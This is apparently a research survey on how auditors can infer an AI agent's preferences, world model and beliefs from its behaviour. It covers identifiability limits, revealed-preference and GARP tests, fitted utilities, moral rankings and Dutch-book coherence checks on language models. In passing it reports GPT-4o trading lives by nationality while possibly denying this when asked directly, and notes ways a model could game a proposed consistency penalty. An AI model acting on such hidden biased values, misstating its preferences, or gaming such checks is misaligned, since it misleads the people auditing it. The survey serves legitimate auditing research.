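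Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat each such explanation as a pair of a reward function R and a planner p. The reward function assigns a number to every action in every situation. The planner is a rule that turns any reward function into behaviour, and it contains all of the agent's skill, bias and error. The pair fits the observed behaviour π if p(R) = π. For any behaviour π and any reward function, some planner makes the pair fit, because a planner can produce π whatever the reward function is.

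Scientists usually deal with an excess of explanations by choosing the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the pair, and find that it doesn't help. These three absurd pairs are about as short as any pair that fits:

- a planner that ignores rewards and produces π, with a reward of 0 for everything
- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever π does and 0 for anything else
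- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for whatever π does and 0 for anything else

Each of these pairs needs only π and a few more lines of code, and no pair that fits can be much shorter than π, because it has to generate π. Simplicity also doesn't distinguish a goal from its opposite. If a sensible pair (p, R) fits, so does (−p, −R), where −p is the planner that treats every reward as its negative. The two minus signs cancel and add almost nothing to the program's length.

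The result assumes a reasonable programming language, since someone could design one in which the right answer is a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation of human behaviour is much longer than the absurd ones, because it would have to include, for instance, why an irrelevant number seems to sway people's bids for chocolate more than their bids for wine. This may be wrong. The shortest way to generate a person's behaviour might use the person's real goals and habits of thought, just as the shortest way to generate the paths of the planets uses the law of gravity. But then the sensible explanation would only be as short as the absurd ones, so its length still wouldn't identify it as the right one.

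More observation can't decide between the explanations either, because the argument already assumes the observer knows what the agent does in every situation. There is also no safe way to act on a guess. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a proof that however someone acts on behalf of an agent with unknown rewards, the outcome under some reward function falls short of the best result by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

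An assumption about the planner does help. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption because observation alone can't supply it. Economists often assume that buyers are rational, and Afriat's theorem then gives the condition under which some utility function could explain a set of purchases. Many researchers who infer rewards from behaviour instead assume that the agent is "noisily rational", meaning it makes random mistakes but chooses better options more often. This assumption fails when mistakes are systematic. For example, if an agent books window seats only out of a bad habit, researchers who assume noisy rationality will wrongly infer that it likes windows.

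The paper concerns humans, but the theorem holds for any policy. Auditors of AI systems have evidence that observers of humans lack, such as the reward that developers used in training. The reward can be a good reason to prefer the explanation "wants to save money" to "wants to waste money and is bad at it". It is weaker evidence about the exact goal, because a system can learn to pursue something that was only correlated with the reward during training.

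### A misread menu

Even an agent with a fixed ranking of all the options may recommend something odd because it misunderstood the question. In *Choice via AI*, Kops and Tsakas (2026) give the example of a user who asks an AI for the most interesting economics paper on political polarisation. The AI takes "economics" more broadly than the user does and recommends an article from a political science journal.

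In this model, the agent interprets a menu S as a menu I(S), which may differ from S and which nobody else can see. It then recommends the option it ranks highest in I(S). The only restriction is monotonicity, meaning that if S is part of a larger menu T, then I(S) is part of I(T).

Suppose the agent is offered a coach and a night train and recommends the coach. It may have overlooked the night train, so its choice does not show that it prefers the coach, although in ordinary economics it would. The auditor then adds a flight, and the agent recommends the flight. Since the agent noticed the coach on the small menu, by monotonicity it also noticed the coach on the large one. It chose the flight over an option it had noticed, so it prefers the flight to the coach.

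Now suppose the agent recommends a flight over a hire car, but switches to a coach when the auditor adds one to that menu. By the same reasoning, it prefers the coach to the flight. No monotonic misreading can explain both results. Kops and Tsakas prove that if the recommendations contain no such cycle of any length, some ranking and some monotonic reading together explain them all.

Even when an agent passes this test, much of its ranking remains unknown. In one of their examples with three options, the recommendations show only that the agent ranks x above y, and z could be first, second or third. An agent's recommendations could therefore suit a client on every menu even if the agent's ranking differs from the client's.

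To recover the whole ranking, the auditor needs a stronger condition, double monotonicity, which requires that I(S) is part of I(T) exactly when S is part of T. Kops and Tsakas show that only relabellings meet it, in which the agent takes each option for exactly one option and no two options for the same one. In a travel version of their example, an agent prefers flights to trains and trains to coaches, but it reads "flight" as train, "train" as coach and "coach" as flight. Asked to choose between a flight and a train, it sees a train and a coach and recommends the train, so an auditor who took the choice at face value would conclude that it prefers trains to flights. Asked to choose between a train and a coach, it recommends a flight, which isn't on the menu.

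An auditor can learn how an agent interprets labels by offering it menus with a single item. For example, if the menu lists only a flight and the agent recommends a train, it reads "flight" as "train". Once the auditor has translated all the labels this way, the auditor can work out the agent's full ranking from its choices on larger menus.

The method is hard to use on a language model. Kops and Tsakas assume one fixed recommendation per menu, but a model's answers vary from draw to draw, so a single apparent cycle might be due to chance. The number of menus also grows quickly, from seven with three options to 1,023 with ten. Monotonicity may fail too, because adding a first-class fare might change how a model interprets "cheap" and lead it to stop considering a ticket that it considered before.

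### Two world models, opposite treatments

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, grant the auditor far more. They assume that the agent maximises expected utility and that the auditor can observe that utility. The auditor does not know the agent's world model, which they represent as a set of variables, each determined by some of the others and by hidden factors. They claim only that a network behaves as if it contained such a model, not that it does contain one.

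They also assume that the agent is grounded, meaning that its beliefs about what each decision leads to in its original environment are correct. This is plausible for an agent trained there by trial and error. The auditor needs the same information, so the data must include results for every decision, even those the agent rarely makes.

Bellot and colleagues call the agent weakly predictable after a change in the environment if the auditor can rule out at least one decision, because in every world model that fits the data, some other decision is better. They call it strongly predictable if the auditor can rule out all decisions but one.

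Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, here called A and B. There are five equally common types of patient, but nobody can see which type a patient is. Two of the types have controlled blood pressure. The AI has learned exactly how often patients recover on each treatment, with and without controlled blood pressure. Doctors now want to use it for patients who also take a drug that brings everyone's blood pressure under control. Two world models fit everything the AI has learned:

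| Patient type | Blood pressure controlled without the drug? | Recovers without the drug on | Recovers with the drug, pro-B model | Recovers with the drug, pro-A model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | B only | B only | B only |
| 2 | No | B only | Neither | A only |
| 3 | No | A only | B only | A only |
| 4 | Yes | Both | Both | Both |
| 5 | No | Neither | B only | A only |
| Recovery rate | | A 40%, B 60% | A 20%, B 80% | A 80%, B 40% |

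Without the drug, the models agree about every patient, and an AI with either model prescribes B. With the drug, an AI with the pro-B model still prescribes B, but one with the pro-A model switches to A. We therefore can't tell from any record of an AI's earlier prescriptions whether it will switch.

The first theorem in the paper gives the exact condition under which an auditor can rule out a decision. Patients whose blood pressure was already controlled tell the auditor something, because the drug changes nothing for them. For everyone else, the result could be anything. So the auditor takes the worst case for one decision, d, and the best case for its rival, d*. When the agent sees no further information about the patient before deciding, the auditor can rule out d* exactly when some d satisfies

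P_d(z, recovery) − [P_d*(z, recovery) + 1 − P_d*(z)] > 0

Here the change fixes the variable at the value z (controlled blood pressure), and P_d(z, recovery) is the share of all patients who, under decision d in the original environment, had that value and recovered.

In the example, 40% of patients already had controlled blood pressure. All of them recovered on B and half of them on A. With the drug, B therefore cures at least 40% of patients, and A at most 20% + 60% = 80%. B's minimum minus A's maximum is −0.4, so the auditor can't rule out A. The auditor can't rule out B either, because A cures at least 20% and B at most 100%, a difference of −0.8. If 80% of patients had already had controlled blood pressure, with the same recovery rates among them, B would cure at least 80% and A at most 60%. The auditor could then rule out A, and because there are only two treatments, the agent would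 be strongly predictable. At these recovery rates, ruling out A requires that more than two thirds of patients already had controlled blood pressure.

The converse also holds. If the condition fails for every pair of decisions, there are world models that fit all the data but imply different best decisions. No analysis of the same data can then determine which decision is best without further assumptions.

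Real agents only roughly maximise, so Bellot and colleagues add a margin λ. The agent reliably rejects an option only if another one beats it by more than λ, so the difference in the condition must exceed λ instead of 0. In the variant with 80% of patients, the difference is 0.2, so the auditor can still rule out A if the agent's margin is 0.1 but not if it is 0.3. Someone has to choose λ, and with a margin of 1, any choice would be acceptable.

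Other imperfections also widen the range. If the agent's beliefs may be wrong by up to 0.1 on a standard measure of distance between probabilities, the two differences fall from −0.4 and −0.8 to about −0.55 and −0.88. If the agent pursues its own notion of health, which agrees with the doctors' at least 90% of the time when a patient recovers, the differences fall to −0.64 and −0.82. If the agent's goal has no known connection to the observed one, both fall to −1, the lowest possible value, and the data become useless.

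Bellot and colleagues prove that if an agent learns that conditions have changed but not how, an auditor can't rule out any decision the agent might make, however much data there is from the old environment. Many open settings are like this. For example, an agent that moves from one company's booking system to another's may know that the refund rules differ without knowing what the new ones are.

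Some of an agent's beliefs cannot be inferred from its behaviour, even in the original environment. Under one definition, a decision is fair to a person if the outcome would have been the same had they belonged to a different group. Bellot and colleagues show that behaviour never reveals whether an agent believes its decisions are fair in this sense, because any behaviour is consistent with believing that they are.

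These are worst-case limits, so they allow for every world model that fits the data. Forecasters may do better in practice if some models are much more plausible than others.

### What a competent agent gives away

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict the paper on limits, although it shares all three of that paper's authors. Richens, Abel and colleagues prove that the behaviour of a sufficiently competent agent contains an accurate model of its environment, and they give a procedure for extracting it. A world model here means the transition probabilities, which give the chance that action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′.

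The environment must have finitely many states, all visible to the agent and all reachable from one another, and its probabilities must not change over time. The agent must accept goals made up of several sub-goals in sequence. Its failure rate δ must also be limited, meaning that on every goal with up to n sub-goals, it succeeds at least (1 − δ) times as often as the best possible agent would.

In this procedure, the auditor asks the agent to choose between two predictions. Suppose a robot's gripper picks up a part on 30% of attempts, and an auditor wants to estimate this rate without watching the gripper. The auditor gives the robot a goal that it can meet either by pressing a left button and then making ten attempts of which at most k succeed, or by pressing a right button and then making ten attempts of which more than k succeed. The right button is better for k = 2, with a 62% chance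 of meeting the goal, and the left button is better for k = 3, with a 65% chance. A perfect agent therefore switches from right to left at k = 3. The auditor can detect this switch from the robot's first move for each k, and so estimates the gripper's success rate at 3 out of 10.

An imperfect agent may switch a little early or late, but Richens and colleagues prove that the error is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

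where P is the true probability. For a P of 50%, a failure rate of 10% and goals with 101 sub-goals, the estimate is within 7.5 percentage points. With 10,001 sub-goals it is within 0.75 points. Even an agent with a failure rate of 90% reveals P to within about 22 points at the shorter length, because long goals punish ignorance so heavily.

Richens and colleagues prove that no limits on the transition probabilities can be inferred from the behaviour of an agent that optimises only for the next step. Such an agent has to identify which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work.

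They also tested the procedure on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely on some goals, which broke the assumption about failure rates. Yet the average error of the extracted models was still roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the goal length that the agents could handle. This is encouraging, although a booking website has far more than 20 states.

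Later work relaxes the assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the proof to agents that choose at random, if their failure rate is below one half, and to agents that can't see the whole state. For agents that can't see the whole state, the goals still refer to the true states, so an agent may reach a goal without knowing it. If the goals refer only to what the agent can see, the guarantee can fail. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici et al., 2026) proves that agents that carry out intentions expressed in language must have at least a partial world model, covering the states and actions that matter for those intentions.

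### Why the results are compatible

In the medical example, both world models have the same transition probabilities, meaning the probability of each combination of blood pressure and recovery after each treatment. In a repeated version of the task, the extraction procedure would recover these probabilities correctly, but it would not reveal whether blood pressure affects recovery or a hidden factor affects both. The right prescription for patients on the drug depends on which of these is true. Richens and colleagues point out that adapting to new goals in a familiar environment requires less causal knowledge than adapting to a new environment.

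The result also avoids the problem of opposite goals, because it requires only that the agent succeeds. A robot that aims to fail but always chooses the wrong way to do it would press the same buttons and reveal the same probabilities. An auditor can learn about the world from an agent without learning the agent's goal.

However, the auditor learns how the environment actually behaves, and predicting an agent with false beliefs requires the agent's own world model. Richens and colleagues show that the procedure can also recover this model if the auditor assumes that the agent acts almost as well as possible, judged by its own beliefs. This replaces a measurable assumption about success with an assumption about rationality, which, by Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, behaviour alone can't confirm.

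### What extra data buys

The most direct remedy for the medical example is an intervention. If the AI has also learned from a trial in which patients took the drug, the auditor can tell what it will prescribe. Trials that match only part of the new situation also help. Suppose a new clinic controls both blood pressure and diet, and that 30% of patients in ordinary practice have both under control. If all of these patients recover on B and half recover on A, the difference in favour of B could be as low as −0.55, so the auditor can't rule out A. Now suppose that in a trial that controls only blood pressure, 80% have both under control. With the same recovery rates, the difference is at least 0.2, and the auditor can rule out A.

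Another remedy is to make the drug one of the agent's own actions. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proves that we can recover the effects of an agent's actions when its average failure rate on suitable goals is low, even if the agent sometimes chooses at random. Without further assumptions, we still cannot tell what would have happened to the same patient under the other treatment.

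Varied bets can show how strong a belief is. A simple bet can't distinguish an agent that puts the chance of the meeting moving at 20% from one that puts it at 40%, because both will bet that it won't move. Nayebi offers the agent a choice between a prize if the meeting moves and the same prize from a lottery with known odds, and repeats the offer at different odds. With ten lotteries at 5%, 15%, 25% and so on up to 95%, the first agent prefers the bet on the meeting twice and the second prefers it four times, so the share of times each agent chooses that bet matches its belief.

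All these methods assume that the auditor can tell the agent which task it faces. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) instead considers agents that have to work out their situation from what has happened so far. Any information such an agent has about the world must be in its memory, so an auditor has to study how the agent's history shapes that memory as well as how the agent responds to stated goals.

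Assumptions about error are harder to obtain than data. Suppose the medical AI prescribes A to a patient on the drug. It may have the pro-A model, or it may have the pro-B model and choose so carelessly that it can prescribe A despite a 60-point difference in recovery rates. The auditor can rule out the second explanation only by assuming a smaller margin of error, perhaps based on how the AI chooses in cases where its beliefs are known.

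## Experiments on choices: are preferences consistent?

An observer can work out what an agent wants only if some set of preferences could explain its choices. Economists check this for shoppers with a method called revealed preference, which assumes that a buyer presumably likes what they chose at least as much as anything else they could have afforded. Each purchase is therefore evidence of how the buyer ranks the options. If the rankings from different purchases contradict each other, no utility function can explain all the purchases. Researchers now run this test, and several simpler ones, on language models.

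### Contradictory purchases

Suppose an agent has $900 to spend on hotel nights and guided tours for a client. One week a night costs $100 and a tour costs $200, and the agent buys one night and four tours. With nights listed first and prices in units of $100, the prices are (1, 2) and the bundle is (1, 4). Another week the prices are (2, 1) and the agent buys (4, 1). It spends its full budget of 9 both weeks.

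In the first week, however, (4, 1) would have cost only 6. The agent could have bought that bundle and had $300 left for more nights or tours, but it chose (1, 4), so it must rank (1, 4) higher. In the second week, (1, 4) cost 6, but the agent bought (4, 1). Each bundle would have to rank above the other, which is impossible.

The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) forbids such contradictions, including ones that run through a chain of purchases. A buyer who chose x when they could afford y, and y when they could afford z, violates GARP by choosing z when x is strictly cheaper. By Afriat's theorem (1967), a set of purchases satisfies GARP exactly when some utility function explains all of them.

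Few buyers satisfy GARP perfectly, so economists measure the size of the failure with the critical cost efficiency index (CCEI). They count a comparison only if the bundle the buyer passed up cost no more than a fraction e of what the buyer spent, and they lower e until the contradictions disappear. In the example, the other bundle cost 6/9 of the budget both times. The contradiction disappears once e falls below 2/3, so the index is 2/3. Roughly speaking, the agent may be wasting a third of the client's money. A buyer with no contradictions has an index of 1.

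### A complete test without correct answers

Most benchmarks need an answer key, but a question about how many guided tours to buy has no correct answer. In *Revealed Rationality*, the economist Isaiah Andrews argues that results like Afriat's remove the need for one, because they give conditions that are both necessary and sufficient for choices to fit a utility function. Every utility maximiser satisfies GARP, so a violation proves that no utility function fits. If there is no violation, some utility function fits, so no further test of the same purchases could show that they are irrational by this standard. A benchmark that checked only pairs of purchases for contradictions could miss a cycle of three, so it would lack this guarantee. The auditor needs only the model's answers to budget problems, and software can generate any number of these problems.

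These problems should all give the model the same role. A model may rightly buy different things as a student than as an executive, so Andrews recommends testing for consistency within a role. But the model should be consistent across different wordings of the same problem. Software can create the formal problem first and then describe it in several ways. If the model's answers contradict each other, that counts as a violation.

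Developers could also use the index in training by subtracting a penalty of 1 − CCEI from the model's reward. The penalty would be 1/3 for the holiday purchases and zero for any consistent buyer, whatever its preferences. An obvious weakness of this proposal is that a model could avoid the penalty by ignoring prices and always spending half its budget on each good, because that rule maximises a utility function (the product of the two quantities). An agent that spends every budget on tours because the tour company pays it a commission would also avoid the penalty, because its choices are consistent even though its aim is bad.

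In 2015, the economists Federico Echenique and Kota Saito published a similar theorem for choices under uncertainty. It gives the exact condition under which one set of probabilities and one utility function explain how someone divides money between assets. *Revealed Rationality* found no published test of this kind on a language model.

### Budget experiments

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, gave GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, 25 budgets of 100 points to divide between two goods at random prices. They repeated this 100 times in each of four domains: risky assets, money now or in a month, money for oneself or a stranger, and meat or tomatoes. The average consistency index was above 0.997 in every domain, higher than people scored in a parallel experiment.

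The result is now mainly of historical interest, and two-good budgets are an easy test because the half-and-half rule would get a perfect score. Chen and colleagues learned more by changing how they worded prices, first as "1 point = X units" and then as "Y points = 1 unit". The budgets stayed the same, but the scores fell significantly. A buyer acting on one stable ranking would have scored well both times.

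Giving the model an age, gender, education or ethnicity did not change its consistency much, but professional roles may matter more. Wen (2025), cited in *Revealed Rationality*, found that roles such as "economist" or "biotechnology expert" substantially reduced compliance with GARP. An auditor who tests only the default assistant could therefore overestimate its consistency in a specialist role.

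### Utilities for 500 outcomes

Budget problems cover only goods with prices. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked whether language models have consistent preferences about the world in general. They described 500 outcomes, ranging from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth, and asked 23 models which of two they would prefer. The models had to answer only "A" or "B". The researchers presented each pair in both orders, usually sampled ten answers per prompt, and recorded how often each outcome won.

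They then fitted a utility to each outcome in the form of a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²) )

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the difference into a probability. If x has a mean one unit above y's and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x 84% of the time. A good fit means a single scale explains most of the choices. The fit improved with model size, and in the largest models fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

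Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems emerge in language models as the models get larger. Some of the values were disturbing. They compared GPT-4o's utilities for different numbers of lives saved and calculated that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. They noted that the model may deny this preference if asked directly.

### What a forced choice hides

The models in that experiment had no way to answer that all lives count equally. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) repeated the comparison of lives with GPT-4o for 11 countries. On a four-point scale with no neutral answer, the model again favoured some countries over others. On a five-point scale with a neutral answer, it chose "No preference" every time.

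This is strong evidence against reading the exchange rates as settled convictions. It doesn't make them meaningless, because the model may just have learned that equality is the acceptable answer. An agent that has to send the only ambulance somewhere can't choose "No preference", and the forced ranking might predict its choice, though neither study tested a decision like that.

*Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) compared how 24 models ranked 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, in abstract questions and in 3,000 concrete dilemmas. When the abstract questions allowed "equal" or "depends", the models gave one of those answers between 48.2% and 100% of the time. The remaining firm answers matched the models' forced choices in the dilemmas more closely. For Llama 3.1 405B, the rank correlation was about 0.7, compared with 0.2 when every abstract question required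 a firm answer. But when the dilemmas also allowed neutral answers, the correlation for many models fell to zero or below, because too few firm answers were left to rank the values reliably.

Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o, when forced to choose between $3,000 and a car, picked whichever was option A. When the sum was $10,000 it took the money in either position, and when it was $1,000 it took the car. They concluded that always answering "A" is how the model expresses indifference, and that averaging the two orders correctly turns this into a 50–50 split. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) supports part of this explanation. Position alone decided none of 1,260 comparisons in which one option was better in every respect, but 14% of those that involved a trade-off and 42% of those between options of equal utility.

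Indifference is not the only possible explanation, however. It could also be a preferential gap, like the one between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album. A small rise to $3,100 would have helped to tell the two apart, but a jump to $10,000 can't. Forced answers can hide several different things, which an auditor can separate only with extra questions:

| What lies behind the answers | What forced choices look like over both orders | How to check |
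|---|---|---|
| Indifference | The same letter every time, or an even split | Improve one option slightly, and the model should switch to it |
| A preferential gap | The same letter every time, or an even split | Improve one option slightly, and nothing should change |
| Random answers | An even split | Improve one option greatly, and the split should stay even |
| "It depends" | A letter that rests on details the model has assumed | Supply the missing details |
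| Refusal | An arbitrary letter, or an answer that the software discards | Allow refusals and count them |

### Better versions of the same option

A model's preferences may still be inconsistent when one outcome is improved, even if they contain no cycles among 500 fixed outcomes. If it prefers a night train to a coach, it should also prefer a night train with a private cabin to that coach. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested this with 100 outcomes from *Utility Engineering*. They used a language model to write three weaker and three stronger versions of each outcome, then compared all seven versions with 30 other statements, 20 times each. A series of seven versions passed if the outcome never won less often after an improvement.

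On average, 59.5% of the series passed. Results for the 16 model configurations ranged from 10.1% for a base model, which had only been pre-trained, to 80.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning. The models could usually distinguish better versions from worse ones, since their choices matched the intended order in 97.3% of direct comparisons.

These results count against the claim that consistency grows with size. With reasoning on, the mid-sized GPT-5.4 Mini passed 74.3% of its series, while the full GPT-5.4 passed only 58.6%. Reasoning helped all three GPT-5.4 models, especially the smallest, whose pass rate rose from 25.3% to 58.2%, but it lowered GLM-4.5's from 79.5% to 70.7%. Pass rates were about 40% for outcomes about religion and personal freedom, and much higher for those about life and species. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce the disagreements in their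 training texts.

Their pass mark is strict, because one small dip fails a whole series, although most series rose overall. But it is also lax, because a series passes if the model makes the same choice whichever version it sees. The average results for Opus 4.6 hardly changed from the weakest version to the strongest, so its lead may partly reflect choices that the improvements didn't affect.

### Moral rankings

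Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, ran a test with no averaging. Each question described two situations that violated different moral principles and asked which was morally worse. The seven principles were physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty and sanctity, which make 21 pairs. The researchers put every pair to five models at six levels of severity and in two orders, which gave 60 sets of 21 choices. They read the probabilities of the answers "1" and "2" directly from the model, so they didn't need repeated samples.

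They applied three standards to each set:

- Under the weak standard, there must be a ranking that the model follows at least half the time on every pair. Of the 60 sets, 36 passed.
- Under the strict standard, the model must follow the ranking at least 90% of the time on every pair. Eight sets passed, six of them from GPT-5.2.
- Under the mixture standard, the model may draw at random from several rankings. Thirteen sets passed.

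A set can pass the weak standard and fail the mixture standard. Suppose a model always judges x worse than y and y worse than z, but splits evenly between x and z. The ranking x, y, z, from worst to best, satisfies the weak standard. But every ranking in a mixture would have to place x as worse than z, so the mixture could not produce an even split.

Passing 36 sets out of 60 is far better than chance. If the model chose by coin toss in each pair, only about one set in 416 would produce a consistent ranking. But swapping which situation came first changed the ranking, or the pattern of violations, in 26 of 30 cases. In one set, xAI's model Grok ranked physical harm as the worst violation before the swap and as the second least bad after it. A habit of favouring the first situation can even create a ranking. If the principles always appear in the same sequence, a model that always answers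 "1" will rank them in that sequence, and swapping the order will reverse the ranking.

After Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models passed both the weak and the mixture standards. All four put physical harm first and disloyalty last, as most people had in an earlier experiment. But Google's Gemini had failed the mixture standard on every one of its separate sets, so the averaging had created the order. A small example shows how this can happen:

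| | First set | Second set | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| x judged worse than y | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| y judged worse than z | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| x judged worse than z | 40% | 90% | 65% |

Both sets contain a cycle, but the average gives the tidy ranking x, y, z.

A model may have good reason to rank principles differently when the violations are more severe, but not when only the order of the two situations changes. All five models ran without reasoning, so they may do better with it.

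### Willingness to pay for a hotel room

Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, tested choices closer to the work of a real travel agent. They asked three models to choose between two hotel rooms on a user's behalf, for 240 pairs of rooms. The rooms differed in price and six other features. The researchers fitted a formula that gives each feature a weight, then divided by the weight of price. For example, if club access adds eight points to a room's score and every extra HK$100 subtracts one, the model acts as if club access were worth HK$800. They compared the results with those of an earlier study of people choosing rooms in a Hong Kong hotel:

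| Implied value in HK$ | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour view | 511 | 116 | 264 | 771 |
| Club access | 1,874 | 1,349 | 849 | 437 |
| Wine and beer in the free minibar | 325 | 304 | 165 | 226 |
| Free cancellation | 1,616 | 712 | 439 | 122 |

The formula fitted Gemini's choices very well and Llama's moderately well, so these models had fairly consistent preferences when the prompt was fixed. Four smaller models did not, as the formula fitted their choices poorly. Their problems included always choosing the first room and apparently preferring higher prices.

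The implied values changed greatly with the description of the user. When the user was a student on a tight budget, Gemini took the cheaper room every time. When the user's company was paying for everything, the implied value of club access rose to HK$92,562, although no room cost more than HK$3,200. This figure is the weight on club access divided by the weight on price, so it became huge because the weight on price was close to zero, and it doesn't mean that Gemini would pay that much. Giving price less weight is reasonable when the company pays, so neither shift is a sign of inconsistency.

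Another change is harder to interpret. When Reusens and colleagues removed the prompt's explanation that club access included breakfast and evening cocktails, the value that Llama placed on access fell from HK$1,874 to HK$864. They warn that sellers could manipulate travel assistants by describing a feature at length. That may be true, but the explanation also specified what access included, and a client might well pay more for a room on learning that breakfast is included. A cleaner test would lengthen the description without mentioning any new benefits.

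### Two wordings of the same vote

Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, tried to change only the wording of a choice. They asked 82 models from 11 families to imagine a vote in which every living person must choose A or B. Everyone who chooses A survives, but those who choose B die if fewer than half of all voters choose B. The first wording describes what happens to "you" after each choice. The second describes what happens to the group, and mentions that everyone survives if most people choose B.

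Each model answered each wording 20 times. The models chose B in 4.3% of answers to the first wording and 68.8% of answers to the second. Mistral's three models rose from 0% to 100%, while DeepSeek's three rose only from 25% to 35%. Refusals and other unusable answers made up 98 of the 1,640 responses to the first wording, mostly from Claude models, and 166 of the 1,640 to the second. Excluding them changes the shares to 4.5% and 76.5%, so they don't explain the difference.

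The same votes lead to the same deaths under each wording, but it may still be rational to answer them differently, because the best choice for someone who cares about others depends on how those others will vote. If everyone reads that a majority for B saves everybody, more people may choose B, which makes it safer and more useful to join them. An agent that cares only about its own survival has no such reason to change its answer, since A is always safe. One-letter answers can't show whether the models reasoned about other voters or just reacted to the tone.

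### Why some designs find stable orderings

Much older models than those in the moral test did very well on a different task. *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2025) collected 60,000 choices between gambles from ten versions of Llama 2 and 3. One gamble, for example, offered a 7/24 chance of $5.00, and another an 11/24 chance of $4.00. Only 11 of the 600 statistical tests found substantial evidence that a model had violated transitivity.

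Part of the reason is that gambles come with numbers. A model that always takes the bigger prize, or always the likelier win, will rank gambles consistently without weighing prize against probability. Disloyalty and sacrilege have no common scale like this. The gambles also came in sets of five, and random choices would rank five options consistently about 12% of the time, compared with 0.24% for seven. Song and colleagues also combined the two orders of each pair before testing. A model that always chose the first gamble would therefore appear to choose each gamble in a pair 50% of the time, which violates neither of the two rules they tested.

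Studies also differ in how they measure stability. Mazeika and colleagues translated their questions into six other languages, rephrased them and added typing errors, and the utilities they fitted to two GPT-4o models stayed highly correlated. Khan and colleagues examined individual answers to opinion surveys and found that reversing the order of the possible answers often shifted a model's responses by more than the typical difference between countries. These findings are compatible because a correlation across 500 outcomes depends mostly on large differences, such as the one between a free kayak and an asteroid strike. It can stay high even if the model reverses many choices between options of similar value, which are the choices people are most likely to leave to an agent.

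## Experiments on beliefs: do stated probabilities fit together?

Choosing between two tickets of similar value often depends on a probability, such as the chance that the meeting will move. An auditor can test an agent's stated probability before anyone knows the outcome. Suppose the agent puts the chance of a move at 20% and, when asked separately, the chance of no move at 85%. An opponent sells it two betting slips at those odds. One costs 20 cents and pays $1 if the meeting moves, and the other costs 85 cents and pays $1 if it doesn't. The opponent collects $1.05 and pays out $1 whether or not the meeting moves.

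### De Finetti's theorem

In 1937 Bruno de Finetti proved that such a Dutch book exists exactly when no single probability distribution matches all the stated probabilities. Like Afriat's theorem for purchases, his theorem gives a complete test that doesn't require knowing the correct answers, and it applies to any finite list of events.

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, turn the theorem into a measurement. The auditor lists every outcome that the events can distinguish. A stake b on an event with stated probability p costs b × p and pays b if the event happens, and a negative stake is a bet against the event. A linear program, which is a standard method for maximising a sum under simple constraints, then finds the stakes with the highest guaranteed profit:

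profit = max over b of min over outcomes j of Σ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ), with Σ|bᵢ| ≤ 1

Mᵢⱼ is 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 otherwise. The total stake has a limit because an opponent could otherwise double the profit by doubling every bet.

In one case, a model forecast a stock's return for the next day, measured in standard deviations (roughly, the stock's typical daily movement). It gave a probability of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0 and 0.3833 to one between 0 and 1, which add up to 0.7833, but it gave 0.8167 to the whole range from −1 to 1. The opponent buys a third of a unit on each part for 0.2611 in total and sells a third of a unit on the whole range for 0.2722, keeping the difference of 0.0111 whatever the return is. If the return falls within the range, the third of a unit the opponent wins on one part covers the third owed on the whole range. If it falls outside, no bet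 pays.

The profit also measures how far the probabilities are from fitting together. Raising both parts by 0.0111 and lowering the whole by 0.0111 makes them add up, and any correction must change at least one of the three probabilities by at least that much.

The calculation is easy for a few ranges of stock returns, but each additional event can double the number of outcomes. Dragonevskiy (2026) points out in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* that checking full coherence is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every large case. An audit can therefore cover only a selection of a model's beliefs.

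### Fifteen models and 100 stock-days

Andrews and Sarkar drew 50 trading days from the second half of 2025 and two stocks for each day. They showed models a stock's previous 60 daily returns, without its name, and asked for the probability that the next return would fall in a given range. Four basic ranges and their combinations made 14 events. Each question went to a fresh session. Including the variations described below, the experiment collected 365,100 answers from 15 models.

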